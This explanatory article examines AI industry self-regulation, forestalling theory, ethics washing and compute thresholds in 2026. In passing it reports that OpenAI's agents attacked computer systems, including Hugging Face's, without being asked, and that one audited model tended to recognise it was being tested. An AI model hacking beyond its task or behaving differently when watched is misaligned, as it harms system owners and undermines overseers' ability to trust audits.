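# Self-regulation by AI companies, and whether warnings of catastrophe serve the industry

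## What is the dispute over AI companies regulating themselves?

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. Many of the rules on how to test powerful AI systems, when to hold them back and whom to tell if something goes wrong began as policies of the companies that build them. The dispute is mostly about frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. The companies that come up repeatedly are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

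Critics think AI companies write their own rules to prevent binding laws. They often add that the companies' talk of unstoppable progress and AI disaster is good for business. Defenders answer that sound standards require knowledge that only the developers have for now. They also say that the people giving the warnings are sincere, and that many scientists with no commercial stake in AI give the same warnings.

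### Who writes the rule, who checks it, who enforces it

Testing a model before release is one example. Somebody wants to know whether a company's new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, or could break into a computer network on its own. Someone has to choose which abilities to test, decide what score counts as too dangerous, run the tests, and decide what happens after a bad score. Someone also has to deal with a company that skips the tests, or runs them and releases the model anyway.

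Under self-regulation the company does all of this. It usually sets out the procedure in a frontier safety framework, its own policy saying which tests and safeguards apply as its models grow more capable. It may also make a voluntary commitment, a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. ("Of its own" matters here. A company that lies to customers or investors about its testing may still break consumer or securities law.)

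In co-regulation, companies write or apply detailed rules under a law that a public body can enforce. California has had a version of this since it passed a law on frontier AI in 2025. A large developer still writes its own framework, but it must publish and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties if it does not. In July 2026 two members of Congress proposed a similar national law, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version would have required developers to produce risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with duties that varied by the size of the developer.

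At the opposite end of the scale from self-regulation, a public body sets the requirements, judges whether a developer has met them, and can block a model's release. The United States has no such law in force. The nearest proposal is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described as a full licensing regime in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

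| Arrangement | Who writes the test | Who checks the result | What follows if the company skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company | Its own staff, or an outsider it hires | Bad publicity, perhaps resignations |
| Co-regulation | The company, within duties set by law | The company or an independent auditor, answerable to a public body | A fine or a court case |
| Fully public rule | A regulator | The regulator, or an assessor it approves | The regulator can block the release |

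Some arrangements don't fit neatly into one row. Hiring an outside auditor changes who checks a company's compliance, but not who writes or enforces the rules. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company, can belong to either of the first two rows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access and asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies. The promise is self-regulation, but the same access would be part of a co-regulatory scheme if a law required it.

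Governments can also pressure companies without passing laws. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, even measures described as voluntary can involve official pressure.

### The terms of the argument

The first group of critics suspects companies of forestalling, which means adopting self-regulation to make binding law less likely or weaker. This tactic is easy to confuse with federal preemption, a legal effect in which a United States federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. The two can work together, since a company might prefer having a mild federal law that overrides strict state laws to having no federal law.

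Ethics washing means using ethical principles or ethics boards to help a company's reputation while its practices stay largely the same. The company's stated principles cannot prove or disprove the charge without evidence of what it did.

Regulatory capture means that regulation has come to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. It can happen when an agency depends on companies for information or future staff. In arguments about AI, the phrase more often refers to rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow, which would protect those firms from smaller rivals.

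Both the case for self-regulation and the worry about capture rest on information asymmetry, which means that the company knows much more about its product than the regulator does. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If only the companies understand the models, perhaps they should write the rules, but then nobody else can tell whether the rules are any good.

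A catastrophe narrative is a public account in which AI may cause disaster on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave an example in September 2026 by accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives". "Narrative" here refers to the account and its uses, whether or not the account is true.

An inevitability narrative is a public account in which AI progress will happen whatever any company or government decides, usually because if one firm or country holds back, a less scrupulous one will carry on. Combined with the catastrophe narrative, it makes a familiar argument for building AI even though it may kill everyone: the danger is real, but someone will build it regardless, so it had better be someone careful. Amodei comes close to this argument when he writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits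 or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But in the same essay he urges slowing down, which would be pointless if the pace were beyond anyone's control.

### How the dispute developed

Companies began to publish ethical principles for AI around 2016. In September of that year, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a group meant to develop good practices for AI. Google published its own principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project.

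The promises became more specific after ChatGPT made AI a political subject. On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. Within weeks Linda Griffin, head of public policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023) that with no penalties and no watchdog, the promise of safety was a mere handshake agreement and likely to be broken. Critics have repeated this objection ever since. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks and to specify in them at what point a risk would be too great to accept.

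Federal policy then turned against regulation. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order that required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. That spring the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court.

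The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Coxon resigned in the second week of September. On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress, and Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within hours. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia.

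Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. However, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories accepted in its text that it might "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law. At the start of December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. By then, according to Hashim and colleagues, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

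### Avoiding law and profiting from fear

When the four executives called for a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) suggested in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. This is one journalist's reasonable reading of a single weekend, but it treats two questions as one, though they need different evidence.

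One question is whether companies use self-regulation to avoid law. Relevant evidence includes whether they make promises just as legislators start drafting bills, what their lobbyists do to the drafts, and whether they keep the promises once the threat of legislation has passed. This motive need not involve catastrophe, since an executive who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense has just as good a reason to prefer the company's own rules to a legislature's.

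The other question is whether catastrophe warnings help the industry by selling products, attracting investors, crowding out complaints about present harms or burdening smaller rivals. The speaker's sincerity does not settle this, because a sincere warning may still make a product sound impressively powerful and a cynical one may backfire.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing both described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American securities law requires companies to tell investors about material risks, so the warning would probably be there whether or not Anthropic thought it good for the share price. The companies also do not seem to have welcomed the reaction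 to Coxon's warning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the laboratories as being in "full panic" about public dislike of AI and afraid of losing control of the politics, while members of both parties called for new rules.

The answers to the two questions can differ within one company, as Anthropic's conduct in the weeks after Amodei's essay suggests. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could forestall stronger regulation later. Hashim saw the draft as a sign that business interests had won out over the company's safety concerns. Even if that is right, it would not show that Amodei's warning was insincere. People can believe that a technology is dangerous and also believe that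 they should decide how to handle it, whether or not the second belief serves their interests.

The critics also disagree about what the companies are trying to get. Griffin complains that they want too little law. David Sacks, a technology investor and an adviser to Trump on AI, suspects that they want laws that suit them. On the night of Amodei's essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, their position was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick. Sacks would therefore take voluntary action as proof of good faith, whereas Griffin thinks the public should not rely on it. Both suspicions could be true of the same bill if it were mild enough to spare the big firms and still replaced stricter state laws.

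### The main camps

Critics of corporate power, such as Griffin, want enforceable duties and distrust any scheme in which the companies hold the pen.

Some researchers, including Coxon, think the danger of catastrophe is real and that competition is driving the companies to risk everyone else's lives.

According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, opponents of regulation such as Sacks argue that restraint would let China catch up, and Trump has blamed "very negative forces" for fears he considers exaggerated.

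The companies disagree among themselves. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described their positions in mid-September. Amodei wanted the government to regulate the industry and help coordinate a slower pace. OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would work with rival laboratories with or without government support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and some technology leaders took offense at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Less than two weeks later, Zuckerberg and Amodei signed the same voluntary accord.

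## Why would a company regulate itself before the law does?

Safety rules cost money. Testing delays a release, auditors charge fees, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones, which annoys paying customers. A company that adopts such rules before the law requires them presumably gets something in return. Critics of the AI companies think it gets a smaller chance of binding law.

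### The forestalling model

Economists who study pollution have worked out how such a bargain could work. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assumed that consumers have to organise to get a new law. In their model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and consumers then look at the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive because consumers have to recruit members, pay experts and argue with the industry's lobbyists. If they don't campaign, the voluntary standard stands.

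The firms can predict this decision, so they can work out the least they need to do. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to consumers, and a campaign for it would cost them 30 and be sure to succeed. If the firms do nothing, consumers campaign and end up with 70. If the firms adopt a voluntary code worth 75 to consumers, a law would add only 25, less than the campaign would cost, so consumers don't campaign. The firms need to provide only slightly more than 70 to prevent a campaign. If campaigning cost 80 instead, a code worth slightly more than 20 would be enough, and if it cost more than 100, the firms could do nothing. Consumers who find it hard to organise therefore get weaker codes.

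This is a variation on an older model in which an established firm keeps a competitor out of its market, normally by making entry less rewarding. Here the firms keep consumers out of politics by treating them better.

Everyone can benefit. In the example, consumers keep 75 instead of fighting for 70, while the firms avoid both a stricter standard and the expense of lobbying against it. Lyon pointed out in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) that laws are often inflexible, whereas a firm acting voluntarily can choose the cheapest technology that works. If the code disappoints them, citizens still have the money and energy they would have spent on the first campaign.

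The result depends on some strong assumptions. Consumers must be able to see how much good the code does, or the firms could exaggerate it. Either the firms must be unable to drop the code after the campaign ends, or the campaigners must be able to return quickly. The people deciding whether to campaign must be the people who suffer the harm. The firms must also agree among themselves, although each would prefer the others to bear the expense of protecting the industry's reputation. Most of these assumptions are harder to meet in AI. Outsiders struggle to judge how safe a model is, companies can rewrite their own frameworks, and campaigning again later would do little good if the harm is a catastrophe.

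Later theory gives less reason for optimism about who gains from self-regulation. Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts interact over time, and found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. When no regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits activists at the firms' expense. If there is an active regulator, firms instead do it to preempt public rules, and they gain while activists lose.

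### A worked example

A campaign for a law rarely has a certain outcome, so the calculation should include the probability that the law passes. Suppose a proposed AI safety law would cost the industry 100 and has a 60% chance of passing, which makes the expected cost 60. A voluntary code would cost 20 and cut the law's chances to 20%. The code would therefore lower the industry's total expected cost from 60 to 40, with 20 for the code itself and 20 for the law.

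A code can leave the public better or worse off, depending on how much harm it prevents. Suppose the law would prevent 150 units of harm. Without a code, the law has a 60% chance of passing, so the expected harm prevented is 90. With a code, that chance falls to 20%. If the code prevents 30 units when there is no law, the expected harm prevented is 54 (20% of 150 plus 80% of 30). If the code prevents 100, it is 110.

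| | No code | Code that prevents 30 | Code that prevents 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected cost to the industry | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Expected harm prevented | 90 | 54 | 110 |

The break-even point is 75. If the code prevents at least half as much harm as the law would, the public is no worse off.

The industry's expected cost is the same with either code, so it has no financial reason to prefer the better one unless voters and legislators can tell them apart. If they can, a weak code won't make the law less likely, and the industry should be willing to pay up to 40 for a code that will.

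A company might regulate itself to head off stricter laws, and some evidence suggests this can work. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on environmental codes with voters, activists and officials, and found that fairly modest codes reduced support for strict laws in all three groups. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) described, supporters of regulation won 68% of the time when there was no code, 16% when every company joined a weak one, and 4% when every company joined a strong one. Most of the drop came from getting every company to join.

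If the law had only a 10% chance of passing without a code, its expected cost to the industry would be 10, so spending 20 on a code would lose money even if the code killed the bill. Under this model, companies would adopt voluntary codes mostly when a law looks likely.

Government-sponsored voluntary programmes may follow the opposite pattern. Lyon argued in the Regulation article that American officials tend to create them when political resistance has already ruled out anything stronger. The prospect of a voluntary programme also gives an industry more reason to fight compulsory rules. The White House commitments of July 2023 could fit either account, since Congress was discussing AI laws but was not close to passing one.

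### Other motives

A company might want a good reputation with customers and investors. It would then spend on things they can see, such as published principles and a well-known safety team, and lose interest in measures nobody notices. Malhotra notes some evidence that consumers care about prices but not much about corporate responsibility. A hospital or bank choosing an AI system for confidential records may care more about how responsible the company is.

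Companies also fear each other's accidents. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the 1980s, a survey found that Americans trusted the chemical industry about as little as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power firms. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety programme that every member had to join. A company with this fear would support rules for the whole industry, press the most careless firms to improve, and be willing to share safety methods with competitors. A company that cared only about its own reputation would rather keep a safety advantage to itself.

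Another reason is the threat of lawsuits, since a company that expects to end up in court wants evidence that it took reasonable care. It will keep records, copy the precautions its competitors take, and have lawyers review its public promises, because a broken promise can help a plaintiff. It may also avoid writing down a danger it doesn't intend to fix.

A company may regulate itself to keep its staff. Staff matter more in AI than in most industries, because few people can build frontier models and some of them won't work for a company they consider reckless. If this motive is at work, we would expect concessions after protests and resignations, as when Google published its AI principles in 2018. The same motive could also lead a company to lobby for worse laws. de Bettignies and Robinson, two economists, showed in a model that firms can profit from employees who want to put social problems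 right. In some settings, a firm then gains by lobbying for bad public rules and behaving better than they require.

Finally, executives may believe what they say about the dangers. A company whose executives do would likely take expensive precautions that outsiders never hear about, and continue them after the public has lost interest. It may also ask for binding law, because it could lose customers to a less careful rival if it held back alone.

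Law can sometimes benefit firms, which the forestalling model leaves out. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak standard that applied only to the specialists could backfire. Well-chosen standards for both let each rely on the other's effort, and made safety and performance higher than with no regulation. Companies in that position would have a selfish reason to want legislation.

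Companies might also want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Its patents had expired and profit margins were low, but it had a long lead in developing substitutes. According to Lyon in *Regulation*, the pledge showed governments that a ban was affordable. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and DuPont gained more than anyone. The phase-out still benefited the environment substantially.

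### Telling the motives apart

The timing of self-regulation is weak evidence of a company's motive, because a serious accident raises the threat of law, worries customers, upsets staff and frightens executives at the same time. The voluntary accord of September 2026 followed the attacks by OpenAI's agents, as one would expect from nearly any of the motives above.

A company's motive is easier to identify when one pressure disappears and the others remain. If a bill dies and little else changes, a company that adopted its code to forestall legislation can save money by relaxing it, while a company worried about lawsuits or resignations still has its original reason to comply. Spending that customers and legislators can't see is evidence against both forestalling legislation and protecting a reputation as motives. Researchers also have trouble seeing this spending, so internal documents and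 testimony from former staff are more useful here than press releases.

Another useful case is a bill that would turn a company's existing code into law, word for word. If the company already follows the code, the bill should require little change from it and would bind its rivals as well. If the company still opposes the bill, that suggests it values its freedom to change or ignore the code, although it might also fear that legislators would tighten the rules later. Support for the bill is harder to interpret, because a company seeking an advantage like DuPont's would support it too.

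### Ethics washing

In the forestalling model, the voluntary code reduces harm. Critics who began writing about ethics washing in the late 2010s doubted that technology companies' codes did so. Such codes had multiplied quickly. Ben Green's introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*, cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, of which 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Green thought that such principles were usually vague, had no means of enforcement, and addressed the choices of individual engineers but not the business itself.

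Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab before writing *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). The article distinguished three options for a controversial technology: no law, only voluntary ethical principles; a moderate law requiring technical adjustments that don't much affect profits; and a law restricting or banning the technology. Companies tend to support the first two, and Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI" gave them a respectable way to do so. When several American cities banned facial recognition, for example, Microsoft lobbied elsewhere for a milder law with tests for bias.

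In the worked example, a code changes only the chance that a fixed law will pass, but in Ochigame's account the companies' efforts also change which law people ask for. For example, legislators stop discussing whether the police should have a face-recognition system once they start discussing whether it is equally accurate for everyone.

Ochigame's most detailed example concerns software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. In 2018 the Partnership on AI, which the big technology companies had founded, drafted advice to California's courts on minimum standards for such tools. Ochigame and three colleagues thought the courts shouldn't use the tools at all, and objected that the draft would help legitimise them. The final version acknowledged that many experts opposed jailing anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame thought this conceded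 little, because none of the major companies in the group sold the software.

Ochigame also thought that industry money was shaping the academic field. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar charge in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), saying that firms were paying for research to create an illusion of action. But Ochigame conceded that some of the research was useful and that at least one leading researcher had honest intentions. That fits a less conspiratorial explanation, in which companies fund work they find convenient and the researchers believe what they write, though the effect on law could be much the same.

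Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, blamed governments as well as companies, because officials who were unwilling or unable to regulate could turn to ethics as an easy alternative. The European Commission was planning AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asked why it didn't just enforce those rights. As things stood, Wagner argued, people would have to suffer frequent and well-publicised violations before the Commission made the guidelines binding.

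Wagner also proposed criteria for separating serious schemes from thin ones. A company with a serious scheme involves the people concerned early and often, accepts independent outside oversight, explains how it reaches its decisions, and justifies its choice of values. It doesn't treat ethics as a substitute for legal rights, and it states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. The outside audits promised in the September 2026 accord could meet the criterion of oversight if the auditors are independent enough, but they wouldn't show why a company had chosen its limits on risk.

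The critique can also go too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) objected that people disgusted by corporate ethics boards had started to dismiss moral philosophy itself as public relations. Bietti saw ethics as a method of inquiry that doesn't favour self-regulation or any other arrangement, so someone can use it to argue that a company has no right to set the rules.

### Safety techniques as influence

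The early ethics principles were only words, but *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) extends the suspicion about them to engineering. The paper draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that software can reduce the burden the law places on the software's makers, as when file-sharing networks were designed to get around copyright. It distinguishes techniques that help a company avoid existing law from those that help it shape future law.

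Their examples of avoidance mostly involve data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to work out which online advertisements had led to purchases in shops. Neither company saw the other's personal records, so Google could present the deal as protecting privacy while learning a lot about how well advertising worked. In 2021 Google also told the EU that some privacy techniques, such as training a model on people's own devices without collecting their data, would make it hard to comply with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets.

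The argument about changing future law applies more directly to frontier AI companies. Their safety frameworks rely on evaluations, which test what a model can do, and the companies present these tests as rigorous enough to decide when stronger safeguards are needed. But when legislators want to use evaluations, the same companies say the science is young. Amodei wrote of a California bill in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge describe a loop in which the tests are good enough to justify voluntary frameworks but always need more research before they can support a law.

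The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. A company can reasonably think a test is good enough to guide its own decisions this month and too crude to write into law for ten years. But it needs to say what a mature test would look like. Otherwise it can keep calling the science young indefinitely, while its own framework remains the only rule. Legislators could also require companies to publish their results without prescribing any particular test.

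Yew and Judge make related arguments about two other practices:

- **Open-source release.** Google told the EU that open-source software was vital to innovation and should fall outside the AI Act, and the final law contained a partial exemption. Companies then have a reason to stretch the meaning of "open-source" to cover their own models.
- **Automated alignment.** Some methods use one AI system to train or check another so that it behaves as intended. Yew and Judge worry that this makes human oversight look unnecessary and makes it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

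Much of Yew and Judge's evidence comes from the companies' own submissions and publicity, which show what the companies asked for and how they presented it, but not how much the techniques altered any law. For instance, the EU's open-source exemption matched Google's request, but volunteer programmers had reasons to want it too. Yew and Judge also say they are not claiming that the techniques fail to protect people.

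### What a mixed motive leaves standing

A self-interested code can still benefit the public. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, forestalling regulation works because the firms actually cut pollution. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the company fixes the problem, the public is safer whether the company ran the test out of conscience or out of fear of Congress. In the worked example, the industry has the same motive for both codes, but one harms the public and the other benefits it.

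But the benefit depends on what the code contains. Dana and Nadler caution in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that the benefits of self-regulation may be smaller than those of law, and that they depend on the initiative being genuine. A framework can also be genuine and cost almost nothing for now. When Anthropic introduced its framework in 2023, it assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of its Claude models or make them less available. The expensive obligations would come later, with more capable models, and the company kept the power to revise them before then.

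A company that adopts a code to keep the law away also takes a risk, because legislators can see from the code what is feasible. Lyon suggested that citizens might win stronger controls by building on an industry's voluntary efforts. California's 2025 law similarly built on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, and by then the companies could hardly argue that writing one was impossible.

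## How far do sound rules depend on what only the companies know?

Defenders of self-regulation think good rules usually develop as California's 2025 law did, with companies trying out precautions and lawmakers later copying the ones that work. They argue that the people who build a system are the first to find out what it can do and how it fails.

### What the developers know

Developers have models that nobody outside the company has used, and a regulator who could examine only released products would miss them. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal data on the company's models going back to 2023, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Three of the models were unreleased, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The latest, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's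 internal capability index, against 179.4 for the company's best released model.

Developers also know how training goes wrong, which can affect what makes a good rule. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it falls as models improve. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

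Kaplan objected that companies under such a limit on pretraining would compensate with more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic runs thousands of these training exercises, and one badly designed reward can make a model misbehave. Kaplan's evidence came from four Claude models that went through this later stage at about the same time. In an automated audit where lower scores meant less misbehaviour, the model with the weakest pretraining scored 3.19 and the one with the strongest scored 2.67, according to 机器之心. Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because the best-scoring model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Still, no outsider could have made the comparison, and a legislature that passed such a limit without seeing it might have made AI less safe.

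Companies also hold the records of accidents and near misses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). If the year's most famous AI accident fell outside the reporting rules, officials presumably hear about few of the minor ones.

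Statutes are also slow, while a company can rewrite its own policy in a week. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and the Act came into force in August 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act rests on assumptions that don't hold for AI agents, such as the idea that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use.

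Finally, trying a precaution reveals its drawbacks. A legislator can only guess how many days a test will take, or how many harmless requests a new safeguard will block, until somebody has tried it on a real model.

### The case of the compute threshold

Many AI laws apply only to models that took more than a certain amount of computation to train. Legislators like such thresholds because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and because more computation has usually meant a more capable model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Its heaviest duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" is a tenth of that, 10²⁵.

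Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Better algorithms had driven most recent gains in capability. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might now stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations.

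Whether this takes a model outside the law depends on what counts as training. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. Anthropic's figure already includes these later stages, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), so counting them would not bring the models back over California's threshold. The explanatory text of the EU's Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by AI systems), which SB 53's definition doesn't mention, so the same model can have a higher total in Europe than in California.

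Companies can also choose to run their chips on shorter, less precise numbers. Many chips do about twice as many operations in the same time with 8 bits per number as with 16. California counts both kinds of operation equally, so two companies could use identical chips for the same number of weeks and report very different totals.

California's SB 53 probably applies to Anthropic but may not fully cover every Claude model. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" allows for some Claude models above it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the largest ones might well be. But the law requires a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so a Claude model below the threshold could go on sale without one, even if it were more capable than a rival's model above it. A company that reached the frontier using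 only smaller training runs would not be covered by the law at all.

The disclosure matters less in Europe. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would be at 60% of California's threshold but six times the EU's. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

Lower thresholds also go out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. If that rate held, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations this year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Companies also keep buying more chips, so more models of unremarkable ability will exceed that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025)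 forecast that between 103 and 306 models would have passed it by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models that were trained efficiently, while covering inefficient ones that aren't dangerous.

This supports the argument that regulators need the companies' knowledge, and it also shows what can happen when the companies choose when to share it. Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. On 30 November David Sacks objected that this was about a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that the gap was less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models. Sacks could still have been right about other companies' models, but before the disclosure anyone outside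 Anthropic had to guess how much computation its models took. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for some of the Opus models, and lowered the estimate afterwards.

The news also came too late for public comments in California's official review of SB 53's definitions. The California Department of Technology, which must advise the legislature on them, had stopped accepting comments six months earlier, at the start of June.

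### Supplying the facts and choosing the rule

A tax office needs a company's accounts to work out its profits, but it doesn't let the company set its own tax rate. It requires the accounts, checks them against other records and punishes companies for false ones. Legislators could treat training computation the same way. The EU's AI Act already requires a developer to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold. Many developers rent their computers, so the suppliers have records too. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on those suppliers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. SB 53 applies only to developers.

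Some parts of a safety rule don't require knowledge that only the companies have. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An AI engineer can help estimate how likely a model is to contribute to such a disaster, but has no special authority on how much of that risk the public should accept. People who would bear the risk without sharing in the profits might choose a lower limit than the company would.

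California's legislators left much of that choice to the companies anyway. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks. Legislators had also narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. According to the analysis, they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. An annual report to the legislature replaced that power. So when the computation figures turned out to be wrong, no state official could simply change the threshold. This weakness came from a political bargain, and better information from the companies would not have prevented it.

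According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the statute does at least require the Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

The disagreement between Kaplan and Pachocki is another reason not to assume that knowing more gives someone the right to decide. Both have access to internal data that regulators lack, yet they recommend different measures. Pachocki likes pretraining loss because it gives a warning before the riskier stages of training. Kaplan points out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks companies could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since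 customers don't buy a model for it. These are good technical points, but somebody still has to decide how much an early but sometimes wrong warning is worth, and each company has products that one measure or the other would restrict sooner.

Once the data were public, outsiders could analyze them too. 机器之心 reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had been improving roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026, without a comparable acceleration in overall capability. Anthropic's capability index is an in-house version of one from the research group Epoch AI. It draws on the method of Ho and colleagues, which uses models' scores on different tests to place them on a common scale, without assumptions about how much computation went into them. Outsiders can therefore rank released models fairly well without a company's secrets. Unreleased models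 are harder to rank, which is why some companies have agreed to admit embedded evaluators.

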